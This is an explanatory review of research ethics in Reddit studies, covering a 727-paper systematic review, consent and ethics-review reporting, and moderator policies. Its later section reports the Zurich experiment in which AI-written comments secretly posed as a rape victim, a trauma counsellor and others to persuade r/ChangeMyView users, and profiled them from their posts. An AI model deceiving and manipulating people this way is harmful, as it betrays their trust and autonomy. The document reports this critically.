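# Research ethics in Reddit studies: the systematic review by Casey Fiesler and colleagues

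## What did the review examine, and how?

Proferes, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Reddit*, reviewed 727 research papers from 2010 to 2020 that used data from Reddit, a large discussion website. They found that this research was growing fast and that the papers seldom discussed ethics. Fewer than one in seven mentioned an ethics review, and more than a quarter quoted users word for word.

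Nicholas Proferes of Arizona State University led the review. Casey Fiesler was the fourth of its five authors, alongside Naiyan Jones, Sarah Gilbert and Michael Zimmer. Fiesler works at the University of Colorado Boulder, has a law degree and a doctorate in human-centered computing, and studies technology ethics, internet law and online communities. The same five people then wrote a companion review led by Fiesler, *Remember the Human* (Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024), which examined 134 Reddit papers that discuss ethics. Jones had already listed a paper on data ethics next to the systematic review in *New project*, a web note from 2020.

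### Reddit as a source of data

Reddit consists of subreddits, topical communities that users create and moderate, each with its own rules. Proferes and colleagues reported that the site had 52 million daily users and more than 138,000 active subreddits. Its daily users had grown to 130.3 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

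Anyone can read Reddit without an account, except for a few private subreddits. Users vote posts and comments up or down, which affects how visible each one is. When the review came out, joining required only a username and password, and Reddit did not verify email addresses. The site's norms discourage real names, so most people write under a pseudonym, a lasting username that does not reveal their legal identity. But clicking on that username shows everything the account has posted publicly. One post may reveal a person's town and another their job, so the full history may identify someone even if no single post does. People who want to keep a post separate from their main account often create a throwaway account for that one purpose, commonly to discuss something sensitive.

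Researchers can copy posts by hand, but most large studies need an API (application programming interface), which lets software request data from a platform. Reddit's API was free and publicly available when the review appeared. Many researchers instead used Pushshift, an archive founded by Jason Baumgartner in 2015 that continuously copied Reddit posts and comments. In *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues counted 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments in the archive, going back to June 2005. Pushshift returned up to five times as many items per request as Reddit's own API and let researchers search the full text.

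Pushshift's archive could still hold posts that users had deleted from Reddit. Users could ask Pushshift to remove their content, but only if they knew the archive existed, and removal did not affect copies that researchers had already shared with one another.

Ease of access explains much of Reddit's appeal to researchers. Baumgartner and colleagues recount that Facebook and Twitter had restricted their APIs after privacy scandals, while Reddit had not. In a podcast by the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R (*Discussion Guide and Transcript*, 2024), Proferes described scientists moving to platforms that stayed open as others closed off access. Reddit users also sort themselves by topic, so a researcher interested in opioid use can go straight to r/opiates, and posts can be far longer than on Twitter. Proferes added that people discuss drug use and mental health on Reddit in ways that researchers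 cannot get from focus groups.

Reddit changed third-party access to its API in 2023, according to *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026). The once-free API now costs money and places some limits on research, according to Vilkins, Carlon and colleagues in *WHY REDDIT?*, a conference panel published in January 2026. All 727 papers in the review come from before the change.

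In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on human subjects. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2020) requires each board to have at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. Its rules also exempt some research from continuing ethics review. One exemption covers the reuse of identifiable private information that is publicly available, and it does not require informed consent, a person's agreement to take part after learning what the research involves. The exemption's wording sets no limit on how sensitive the information can be. Proferes and colleagues note that many IRBs go further and do not count the use of public social media data as human-subjects research at all, though boards differ.

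### Search and coding

Two of the five authors had done something similar before. Zimmer and Proferes (2014), in *A Topology of Twitter Research*, analysed 382 publications from 2006 to 2012 that used Twitter as their main source of data. For these they looked at disciplines and methods, the number of tweets and users under study, how researchers had obtained the tweets, and what they wrote about ethics. The Reddit review follows that model. (Zimmer also co-wrote a later update, *Updating the Topology of Twitter Research* (2023), for the years 2013 to 2022.)

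For Reddit, the team searched seven databases: ACM, EBSCOhost, EconLit, PLOS One, JSTOR, Scopus and Web of Science. They looked for the word "Reddit" in the title, abstract or keywords, and completed the search on 30 April 2020 with 857 records. They then removed:

- duplicates
- material they could not obtain, even through interlibrary loan
- material not in English
- student theses and dissertations
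- books, though they kept book chapters

That left the corpus of 727 studies. The team put the full bibliography online so others can check which studies it includes. The systematic search seems to have been worthwhile, since Jones had found only about 200 Reddit studies in an earlier, non-systematic review.

Next came the reading. Proferes told PRIM&R that it took about a year and a half to read and classify the papers, which is longer than the gap between the end of the search and publication, so either some of the reading began earlier or the figure is loose. Two student assistants helped with the coding. For each paper the team recorded the publication details, the lead author's institution, country and department, the subreddits under study, the amount and type of data, the tools that collected it and the method of analysis. On ethics they recorded five things:

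- whether the paper explicitly mentioned an IRB or ethics review, even if only to report that the authors had not sought one
- whether it explicitly stated that the authors had sought consent for collecting data
- whether it used direct quotes from Reddit users
- whether it used specific Reddit usernames
- whether it discussed ethics in any capacity

The reviewers also searched Reddit to see whether anyone had shared each paper there, whether it had reached the subreddit that supplied the data, and whether the original researcher had shared it. The findings also cover whether authors mentioned sharing their dataset with other researchers.

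These measures are coarse because a half-sentence about exempt status and a full page on what the board asked for each count as a mention of ethics review. That is a reasonable compromise with 727 papers to cover, and the 2024 review later examined the substance of what the papers said.

### The 727 papers

The corpus contains 2 papers from 2010, 230 from 2019, and 91 from the first four months of 2020. Nearly two thirds of all the papers date from 2018 or later.

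Most first authors (57.4%) worked in departments of computer science, mathematics or engineering, compared with 18.2% in the humanities and 9.6% in medicine and health. The team classed 482 papers as quantitative, 183 as qualitative and 56 as mixed. Reddit's API was the most common source of data, with 149 mentions, followed by Pushshift with 92. Surveys (40) and interviews (20) were much rarer. So most of these researchers had no direct contact with the people they were studying. Someone who downloads a million comments has no natural opportunity, as an interviewer does, to explain the project and ask permission.

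Some of this work is about Reddit itself, and some uses Reddit as a convenient source of text for studying people in general. Proferes and colleagues warn about the second use because conversations on Reddit may not resemble conversations elsewhere. The site's users are mostly male and skew young, and its voting system favours comments that are agreeable, funny or biting. The researchers also warn that models built from Reddit data, including language models, may carry traces of the site's structure into settings where it does not belong.

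The papers named 832 subreddits, and even the most frequently named, r/politics, appeared in only 36 papers. When the team looked up subscriber numbers in November 2020, 19 of the subreddits had more than 20 million subscribers, while 168, about a fifth, had fewer than 10,000. Some would have been even smaller when researchers collected data from them.

Mental health and drug communities were among the subreddits researchers named most often. Researchers named r/depression in 26 papers, r/SuicideWatch in 20, r/anxiety in 16, and r/bipolarreddit and r/opiates in 12 each. Gilbert told PRIM&R that health researchers concentrate on these kinds of communities, which have far fewer subscribers than the big general-interest subreddits but offer material that is hard to find elsewhere.

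People may write about suicidal thoughts or illegal drug use on Reddit because nobody there knows their name. A paper that prints a username or an exact quotation can bring such a post to readers its author never expected. If a reader connects the post to a person, that person could lose a job or a relationship, or get into trouble with the police. Some may be minors, since Reddit accepts users from the age of 13. The risk is higher in small communities, where members may recognise one another from a few details. Proferes and colleagues also cite earlier work that found people in smaller chatrooms were less comfortable with a researcher's presence. Some subreddits, including r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, have their own rules about research.

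### Limits of the method

The coders could record only what researchers reported in their papers. A team might have gone through a full IRB review without mentioning it, and Proferes and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing ethics review is not always standard practice, even for research that clearly involves human subjects. Their ethics figures therefore measure reporting, and researchers' actual conduct could be better than the figures suggest.

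The search would also have missed papers that used Reddit data but did not name Reddit in their title, abstract or keywords. A machine-learning paper, for example, might train a system on Reddit comments and give only the name of the dataset in its abstract. Nobody knows how many such papers there are. They probably discuss Reddit's users less than the papers in the corpus do, since their authors treat the comments as raw text. If so, the true rate of ethics discussion would be lower than the one in the review.

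Proferes and colleagues don't report how often two coders agreed on the same paper. This omission matters more for judging whether a paper discussed ethics "in any capacity" than for recording usernames, which are either there or not.

Many of the papers left out details about their data. In 217 (29.8%), the authors did not explicitly describe how they collected it, and in 282 (38.8%), they neither named the subreddits they used nor said how many there were. A few authors said they kept their collection methods vague for ethical reasons, and two studies used invented subreddit names to protect the communities, but most gave no reason for the missing details. The counts for individual subreddits are therefore minimums, and more than 26 papers may well have used r/depression.

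The gaps also make it harder to describe the typical study. Jones wrote in *New publication*, a short web summary of the findings, that the majority of studies focused on one or two subreddits. That can be true only of the 445 papers whose authors gave a number. In the review's counts, 220 papers used one subreddit and 109 used between two and five, so even if all 109 used exactly two, the total would be 329 of 727, less than half.

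## How many studies reported ethics review or consent?

Proferes and colleagues found that 101 of the 727 papers (13.9%) mentioned ethics review, including any that said only that the researchers had not sought it.

Of the 101 papers, 23 used interviews or surveys, for which ethics boards more regularly require approval. Most of the other 78 described their research as exempt, in phrases such as "was exempt from ethics approval". This could mean that an IRB looked at the project and declared it exempt, or that the researchers read the rules and exempted themselves. Proferes and colleagues say that in many cases nobody can tell which happened. The difference matters because researchers who want to publish have a stake in whether their work is exempt. Boards may have looked at far fewer than 78 of these projects.

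Even fewer papers, 44 (6.1%), mentioned seeking consent, and 31 of those used surveys or interviews. Proferes and colleagues write that this leaves 11 papers that sought consent for other reasons, but 44 minus 31 is 13. The total of 44 is probably right because it matches both the printed percentage and the 683 papers they list as not mentioning consent, so the error is more likely in the 31 or the 11. It hardly affects the result, because 11 papers would be 1.5% of the corpus and 13 would be 1.8%. Either way, almost no researchers who used only existing posts reported asking the people who wrote them for consent. Many ethics boards would not have required it, but people disagree about whether researchers should seek it anyway.

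### Silence in the papers

Surveys and interviews normally require both ethics review and consent, so the papers that used these methods provide a rough check on how often researchers completed a review but did not report it.

The review lists 40 uses of surveys and 20 of interviews. A paper that used both would appear in both counts, so between 40 and 60 papers used at least one of these methods. Proferes and colleagues do not calculate reporting rates for this group, so the percentages below are new calculations from their counts.

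| | Survey or interview papers (40 to 60) | All other papers (667 to 687) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned ethics review | 23 (38–58%) | 78 (11–12%) |
| Mentioned seeking consent | 31 (52–78%) | 11 or 13 (about 2%) |

If all the survey and interview studies went through ethics review, between 17 and 37 of them did not report it. The consent figures are a firmer clue that some reviews went unreported. Of these papers, 31 mentioned consent and only 23 mentioned ethics review, so at least 8 mentioned consent but not review. Researchers careful enough to ask for consent quite possibly went through ethics review too.

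Some of the teams that didn't mention ethics review may have skipped it. Requirements differ between countries, and 300 of the 727 first authors worked at institutions outside North America. Twelve first authors worked at businesses, which may not have an ethics board. The counts don't distinguish teams that forgot to mention their approval from teams that never applied.

If the other papers under-report ethics review as much as the survey and interview papers seem to, their 78 mentions would represent between 136 and 203 papers, or 20 to 30% of the group. At least two thirds would still have had no ethics process to report. The other papers could under-report more or less than this, and the estimate also counts statements that no review took place as reviews. But most of these papers could have had a review only if they under-reported it much more than the survey and interview papers did.

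### Papers that discussed ethics at all

Proferes and colleagues wrote that explicit discussion of ethics was uncommon, but they did not report how many papers discussed it in any capacity. Proferes later told PRIM&R in a podcast that about 25% of the papers discussed ethics, including those in which researchers said only that they had not sought IRB approval. The podcast transcript is approximate, but the accompanying written discussion questions repeat the number, so a transcription error is unlikely.

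A quarter of the corpus, roughly 180 papers, said something about ethics. These should include all 101 papers that mentioned ethics review. The other 80 or so said something else about ethics, perhaps a remark on privacy, so counting only mentions of review would miss a good part of the ethical discussion in this literature.

For the companion review of 134 papers, Fiesler and colleagues examined the ethical issues researchers raised and the methods they justified on ethical grounds, then identified gaps and made recommendations. Fiesler and colleagues name privacy, vulnerable populations and unintended consequences among the complications of working with Reddit data.

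If all 134 papers came from the original 727, they would make up 18% of that set, compared with Proferes's 25%. A stricter standard for what counts as a discussion could explain the difference, since a bare statement about IRB approval gives a reviewer little to analyse. The companion review cannot be used to estimate how common ethical discussion is, because it includes only papers that discuss ethics.

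The review's recommendations cover both methods and reflection, and later papers give some idea of how researchers apply them. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) examines job seekers' posts about unfair hiring. The researchers could have exempted themselves under their IRB's guidelines, but they asked the ethics committee for informal feedback anyway. They cite Fiesler and colleagues' point that such guidelines may not be enough to keep a community safe. They also paraphrased every quotation and considered how to share their findings with the community.

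Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) follow the same guidance in *What Parents Can See*, a study of 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions. They paraphrase their excerpts and print no usernames or post IDs. They plan to release the post IDs separately so that other researchers can rebuild the collection, though this makes the posts easier to find. They withhold the post text and their labels for each post, because a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers.

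Proferes and Gilbert, who co-wrote both reviews, also gave advice on the podcast. Proferes wants researchers to say in print whether they went to an IRB, what it decided and what they did beyond that. This would remove most of the ambiguity around "exempt". Gilbert said the team had recommended working with communities and reporting results back to them, partly because individual consent is so hard to get when a dataset covers tens of millions of people.

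Researchers in the 2021 corpus rarely reported back to the communities they studied. The team found that someone had shared 201 of the 727 papers on Reddit, but the original researchers appeared to have shared only 24. They had posted just 8 in a subreddit that had supplied their data. Gilbert made an exception for communities known for harassment, where announcing a study could expose the researchers to abuse, but still considers it important to study the hateful and violent movements that Reddit has hosted.

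### How later papers use the counts

The 13.9% figure has turned up in an awkward place: in papers whose authors are explaining why they did not seek ethics review.

Nagpal, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Type 2 Diabetes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected a year of posts (48,988) from three diabetes subreddits. They did not obtain ethics approval. Their main reason was that the University of Toronto's guidelines exempt research on public data where people have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and they assumed that this applies to Reddit. They add that more than 100 published studies had already used data from Pushshift, then report that only 15% of the 727 papers mentioned any form of ethical review. They introduce the 15% figure with "However" and then acknowledge a debate about the ethics of such research, so they may have meant it as a concession.

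That reading is harder to support for the follow-up, *Investigating Reddit Data on Type 2 Diabetes Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025). The same five researchers again say that they did not seek approval, but they drop the "However" and no longer acknowledge a debate. The figure now comes directly after the remark about Pushshift's popularity, and together they look like an appeal to precedent. The researchers also now write that fewer than 15% "mentioned undergoing" a review. This wording is a mistake, because the count includes papers whose authors said they had not undergone one.

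The University of Toronto's guidelines may well have exempted both studies. If so, the guidelines are the justification, and the 15% figure adds nothing, because a count of what other researchers wrote can't show what a university requires or that the usual practice is harmless. Proferes and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their figure, urging researchers not to assume that using data is harmless just because it is public. Treating a low rate of ethics review as a reason to skip it also keeps the rate low, so the next team can cite it again.

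Nagpal and colleagues also point out in the 2024 paper that Reddit's terms did not prohibit research. Proferes and colleagues had already warned against relying on this, because a website's terms rarely account for the kind of data a researcher wants or its purpose, and individual subreddits often have their own rules to protect their members.

Journalists have misread the figure in a similar way. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites the 13.9% as evidence that relatively few researchers *seek* approval, but the figure measures how many papers *mention* the subject. The same article is about a study of r/schizophrenia that its authors retracted after complaints from the community, even though they had stated in the paper that they "secured ethical approval". The 2021 coders would have counted that paper among those that mention the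 subject.

### Ethics statements in 2026

Seven Reddit papers from 2026 show how much the need for ethics approval still depends on who decides. Two of them used Reddit posts to study young people and AI companions. Berkane and colleagues' IRB reviewed and approved their project. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, and its institution's review process determined that this was not human-subjects research because the posts were public and the researchers had no direct contact with users. The researchers still treated the posts as sensitive, since some of the writers may have been minors and the subjects included self-harm and suicide.

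A board at Boğaziçi University also made the decision for *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, exempting the project from full review and waiving informed consent. The researchers print the application number, which shows that the exemption was official and makes their statement easier to check than most.

In the other four papers, the researchers seem to have reached the conclusion themselves:

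- In *r/ADHD* (2026), they argue that their study does not meet the US federal definition of human-subjects research, since they had no interaction with anyone and collected no usernames or posting histories.
- In *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among cybersecurity workers, they write that the work was not subject to IRB review because it is a secondary analysis of public data.
- Shekhar and Saurombe (2026), in *Reddit's dark knight*, analysed 6,466 comments about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health-insurance executive. They say formal approval was not required and list the exemption criteria they believe they met.
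- In *Public perceptions of AI in healthcare*, the researchers place their study outside human-subjects research and argue that users had already agreed to third-party access by accepting Reddit's user agreement.

These are reasonable readings of the rules, and several of the teams took precautions. The *r/ADHD* team left out posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed before archiving. *Cyber Exodus* dropped one subreddit from its group comparisons because it had only 12 posts showing symptoms of burnout, few enough that someone might recognise a person. The paper also states that the team was inferring something about the mental health of people who had not consented to it. That disclosure is more useful than the word "exempt", though possibly nobody outside the team had checked the reasoning.

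At least six of the seven papers would count as mentioning ethics review under the 2021 coding, including some whose researchers never submitted the study to an ethics board. The share of papers that mention ethics review could therefore rise entirely because more researchers add a sentence saying they didn't need approval. These seven papers can't show whether the share has risen, because the comparison includes only papers with ethics statements.

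### Newer counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 count for Reddit papers published since April 2020. The closest comparison is *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 108 health studies published between 2010 and 2023. The studies covered several platforms, most often Twitter (42 studies). *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research*, an older systematic review, covered 367 papers.

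| Review | Papers | Any mention of ethics review | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proferes and colleagues | 727, Reddit, all fields | 14% | 6% mentioned seeking it |
| *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research* | 367, Twitter, public health | 39% | No study using only Twitter data sought it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 108, several platforms, qualitative health research | 72% | 13% obtained it |

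To match the 2021 measure, the ethics review figures include papers whose authors said they did not need a review. Zhang and colleagues counted 31 studies that reported approval, 33 that reported an exemption, 14 whose authors said approval was unnecessary, and 30 that did not mention ethics review.

The difference between 14% and 72% in the table probably has more to do with which papers each team counted than with progress over time. The periods overlap heavily. Health researchers are used to ethics boards, and qualitative researchers often quote people, but the Reddit corpus was mostly quantitative and leaned towards computer science.

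Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in reporting between publication years, but this is weak evidence that reporting stayed stable, because their sample contains only one study from 2010 and two from 2011. They did find a difference between countries, which is consistent with local rules having a large influence on what researchers report. Journals' own requirements seemed to matter less than one might expect, since studies in journals with ethics guidance for social media research did not report approval at a significantly different rate from studies in journals without it.

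## Does public posting remove the need for consent?

Almost none of the researchers in the 2021 corpus who worked only from existing posts reported asking for consent. They have a serious argument for not asking, since anyone can read the posts and the people who wrote them chose an open forum. Joseph Reagle, who studies online communities, describes how two earlier researchers, Rodham and Gavin, replied to another, Sharf, that messages on an open board are public acts. On this view, reading r/depression for research is like watching people in a town square. Chancellor, Konstan and colleagues (2024) use the same comparison in *Do Know Harm* to explain why research on public posts does not usually need an ethics board's oversight.

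Asking for consent is also hard. A dataset can cover millions of people, a subreddit's membership keeps changing, and several teams may be using the same posts at once. The owner of a throwaway account may never log in again to see a request. If researchers kept only the posts whose authors replied and agreed, they would be studying people who are still active on Reddit and comfortable with research, and who may differ a lot from the rest.

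Asking for consent can also be intrusive. Someone who wrote two years ago about wanting to die may not want a message about it from a stranger. Even routine invitations can be unwelcome. Chancellor and colleagues describe a team, including one of them, that invited Wikipedia editors to interviews through their user talk pages. The team had IRB approval, but editors use those pages to discuss work on the encyclopedia, and some of them thought the invitations broke Wikipedia's norms. The researchers had to abandon the study.

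These practical arguments don't cover every study. In *‘Scraping’ Reddit posts for academic research?*, Adams (2024) discusses a paper that analysed 83 posts about suicidal thoughts during the pandemic. The researchers wrote that they needed no ethical approval because the posts were public. Writing to 83 people is practicable, so the main reason not to ask them is the risk of causing distress. For a small study of harmless posts, neither argument applies, and the researchers have to rely on the claim that public posts are free to use.

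### What users expect

Proferes and colleagues argue that a post being public doesn't settle whether researchers need consent, because people online make finer distinctions than public or private. They care about who will read a post and what those readers will do with it. Someone might be glad for strangers with the same problem to read about their relapse, but still object to finding it in an academic journal. Members of a small subreddit may also see it as a community, even though anyone can visit.

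In a 2018 survey by Fiesler and Proferes, few Twitter users knew that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should get consent first. But their views depended on who was doing the research and what it was about, and they were more comfortable with large datasets than small ones. Proferes told PRIM&R that people are fairly relaxed about being in a dataset with a billion other tweets, but much less so with only ten or a hundred.

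If Reddit users feel the same way, the difficulty of getting consent is less of a problem than it looks. They would mind least about very large studies, where individual consent is hardest to get, and most about small ones, where researchers could ask. Being unable to ask everyone would then be a decent defence for a study of a million comments but a poor one for a study of 83 posts.

But the survey concerns Twitter, where more people use their real names. Reddit users might worry less about research because they use pseudonyms, or more because they write sensitive things under them. People can also easily say that researchers should ask permission when a survey question doesn't mention any drawbacks, and Chancellor and colleagues point out that people struggle to state privacy preferences when the risks are abstract.

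Other surveys suggest the same, but they don't settle the question for Reddit. Gilbert told PRIM&R that informed consent mattered a great deal to users in the studies she had worked on, and that any awareness of the research made people more comfortable with it. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users chose transparency as what they care about most in social media experiments, more than chose any other factor.

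The case of r/schizophrenia, the community whose complaints led researchers to retract a paper, offers some evidence from Reddit itself. According to Retraction Watch, the moderators then polled users about future research requests, and the subreddit kept its existing rule that moderators must approve all research. The moderators also created a tag that users could display to opt out of data collection, but people didn't use it and the moderators removed it. The lack of use could mean that most users don't mind research, that they trusted the approval rule, or that people who worry about attention from researchers don't want to display a tag saying so.

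Some researchers, including the team behind one of the 2026 papers on AI in healthcare, argue that users have already consented by accepting Reddit's user agreement. The agreement, as Adams quotes it, gives Reddit a perpetual licence to use posts for any purpose and to let others do the same. But this is a copyright licence and contains no information about any particular study, so accepting it can't amount to informed consent. In Adams's view, posting does imply consent to wider use, but deleting the post withdraws it. This protects users better than the usual reading, but it still treats posting as consent, which is hard to justify for research if few users know that researchers read their posts.

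### What Reddit allows

Proferes and colleagues warn that complying with Reddit's terms of service doesn't make research ethical. They rely on a 2020 study by Fiesler, Beard and Keegan of the data-collection rules in many social media sites' terms. A clause that permits copying applies to sensitive posts, such as those on r/SuicideWatch, just as it does to cat photos.

Breaking the terms doesn't make research unethical either. In CITI Program's 2025 podcast *Engaging with Online Communities*, Gilbert said she was very hesitant to give Reddit too much power over who can do research, because some studies may reveal that Reddit is doing something harmful.

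Reddit has had more of that power since it restricted its API in 2023. Pushshift, which supplied data for many of the papers in the corpus, is now a tool for moderators. They need approval to use it, according to Pushshift's user guide, and must follow Reddit's API rules under Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* terms.

Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* has a section for academics. It applies to researchers at accredited universities and to participants in the Reddit for Researchers programme, who get access only for non-commercial purposes. The policy also requires anyone building an app to specify its purpose and to collect data only from the subreddits it needs.

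Reddit is developing the programme with OpenMined, which builds privacy technology. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* says the aim is to let academics study online communities while protecting users' privacy. In September 2024 Proferes told PRIM&R that the programme was still a beta test in which researchers could run queries and export data, and that Reddit planned to let other researchers comment on data requests. OpenMined's later update, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, reported dozens of participants. That is a small number compared with the 230 Reddit papers from 2019 alone, though the policy also covers academics outside the programme.

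One of Reddit's rules may make individual consent harder to get. Apps need a user's explicit consent before communicating with them privately, and they must not spam people with automated direct messages. Read literally, the rule requires a bot to have a person's permission before it messages them, so a researcher couldn't use one to ask ten thousand people for consent.

### Asking the moderators

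Researchers who can't ask every user for consent can still ask the subreddit's moderators. When the review appeared, r/depression and r/SuicideWatch required moderator approval for all research-related posts and surveys. That rule covers researchers who want to recruit participants, but it doesn't obviously apply to those who copy posts without telling anyone.

The rules of r/IndianCountry, a community of nearly 70,000 for Indigenous peoples, go further and require explicit permission for any attempt to study it. Kyle Pittman, its most active moderator, described the process to PRIM&R:

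1. The researcher reads the subreddit's rules and fills in a form with their name, institution, funding sources and supervisors, and attaches any documents from an ethics board.
2. On the same form, the researcher gives a personal introduction, which is a cultural norm in Indigenous communities, and describes their experience in Indigenous studies and how they will compensate participants.
3. The moderators review the documents and contact the ethics board to confirm that the approval is real.
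4. They post the information from the form to a public log on the subreddit's wiki.
5. A moderator, usually Pittman, makes the decision, and any user or other moderator can appeal against it.

The moderators introduced this in 2020, after proposing it to the community and taking comments. Pittman says they have denied many requests because they didn't believe the researcher would give anything back, and that they would turn down a study with full IRB approval if the community didn't trust the person running it. An ethics board would rarely consider either point. Chancellor and colleagues write that boards are often silent about research on online communities, because their job is to protect individual subjects.

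Gilbert told PRIM&R that a community can ask researchers to fill in a form, but those who ignore it and copy the posts anyway face no consequences. Many IRBs don't review that kind of research, so moderators often have nobody to complain to. She told CITI Program that she would like IRBs to recognise these policies, so that a moderator's report of a breach would have some effect.

Permission from moderators is also a rough substitute for consent from users. On r/IndianCountry one person makes most of the decisions, although the public log and the right of appeal give members some control. Without those checks, a subreddit's moderators might welcome research that members would hate, or block a study because it would make the moderators look bad. Even so, researchers should usually take a refusal seriously. *Do Know Harm* reports that community leaders have turned down all four of its authors,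 and that researchers in this position often take the project to a different community.

They make an exception for communities that encourage hate speech or self-harm, where the public may benefit from research that the members oppose. Gilbert makes a similar exception for communities known for harassment. A trans researcher who asks a transphobic community for permission to study it will probably be refused for being trans, and may also face a campaign of harassment. Gilbert thinks that such a researcher can justifiably stay hidden. Consent rules normally assume that the researcher has more power than the people in the study, but here the researcher has less. Gilbert's exception depends on danger to the researcher, so it doesn't cover every community that might refuse.

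### Telling people afterwards

Researchers can also tell a community what they found. Gilbert did this with r/AskHistorians, a subreddit with strict rules about the quality of answers. She wrote a series of posts about her results, which members received well, and later became a moderator there.

Researchers seem to have posted just 8 papers from the 2021 corpus in a subreddit they had studied. Many studies drew on too many subreddits to report back to each one, but even if all 8 came from the 220 papers that used a single subreddit, fewer than 4% of those teams reported back. More often, another user found the paper first. Proferes told PRIM&R that finding out this way that you have been studied can be "kind of cool" or "kind of terrifying", depending on the community.

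Reporting back can't replace consent, because by then nobody can refuse. It does let people object or correct mistakes, though it works better if researchers also talk to them earlier. Gilbert gave CITI Program the example of a network analysis that made r/AskHistorians look authoritarian because its moderators remove so many comments. The researchers hadn't considered why the rules exist, which the moderators could have explained.

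A more ambitious option is to contact people individually after the study and let them withdraw their data. Gilbert's lab has built a tool for this called Bartleby. She would use it only for high-risk studies, and gave an experiment on r/ChangeMyView as an example. Hundreds of teams work with Reddit data each year, so if every study used the tool, users would soon get too many notices about research that barely involves them.

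### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly been joining in with comments written by AI. The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says that they commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

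- The AI saw only the post.
- The AI also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- The AI had extra training on past comments that had won a "delta", the mark that users award to someone who changes their view.

Comments with personal information won a delta 18% of the time, those based only on the post 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Human comments won one 3% of the time. So profiling people made almost no measurable difference, although the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand.

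The researchers defended the study in a note that appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said that people on the subreddit ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI comments but thought the topic was important enough to justify it. Their summary adds that earlier studies of AI persuasion often used paid participants who knew someone was observing them. The university's ethics committee had approved the project.

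The point about secrecy is fair, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may well respond differently. The manual checks are a weaker defence. According to the moderators, the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. If the researchers checked every comment, they read and approved the ones that used these false identities.

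One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who ask first, but that these researchers hadn't asked and were "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". The moderators contrasted the experiment with work by OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of posts from the same subreddit. OpenAI used people's posts without asking each author, but it didn't try to change anyone's mind on the subreddit.

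The town-square comparison may justify observing people who talk in public, but it doesn't justify approaching them under a false identity to see whether they will change their beliefs.

Ethics boards sometimes allow deception. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would check before approving a study without consent. The study should carry only the risks of daily life, be the only way to answer its question, and produce knowledge that justifies it. The researchers should also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that researchers studying a community need consent from whoever is in charge of it.

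The Zurich study does badly on this list. Hurst thinks participants could have felt humiliated, or that something the AI wrote could have triggered them. Gilbert told CITI Program that laboratory studies had already shown AI to be persuasive, and she hadn't seen a convincing account of what a field experiment would add. The researchers had planned to disclose the study once it ended, but Gilbert says nobody got the chance to withdraw. The researchers also dropped posts that had since disappeared from the site, which left 478 of the original 1,061. The other 583 posts don't appear in the results, but the researchers had still experimented on the people who wrote them.

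Three of the five researchers who wrote the 2021 review publicly criticised the experiment. Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, and rejected the idea that manipulating people by deception is low-risk. In *The Ethics of Consent* (2025), Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer point out that researchers in human-computer interaction were already working on the problems the case raised, including research on platforms without explicit consent, the use of bots as undercover participants, and how to debrief people after a large experiment. The field's main professional body has had a research ethics committee since 2016. The Zurich team could therefore have sought help with these questions.

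Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias write in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there is "no question" the study was unethical, though as their title suggests, they aren't against experiments in general.

The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

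In one part of the experiment, which involved no intervention, a model profiled the authors by reading up to 100 of each person's public posts and comments. Under the public-data argument, the researchers needed nobody's permission for this. Yet it is close to what the Twitter users in the 2018 survey were least comfortable with, a researcher looking closely at a few people. If the team had never posted a comment, the study would have been acceptable under the moderators' distinction between observing and manipulating, but some of the people it profiled would probably still have objected.

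## Did the studies protect the people they quoted?

Most of the studies that quoted Reddit users did not protect them, as far as their papers show. Of the 727 papers in the 2021 review, 207 (28.5%) quoted users directly and 68 (9.4%) printed identifiable usernames. Only 18 (2.5%) reported paraphrasing users, which is 8% of the 225 papers that either quoted users or reported paraphrasing them (calculated here from the review's counts). The other 502 papers contained no direct quotes.
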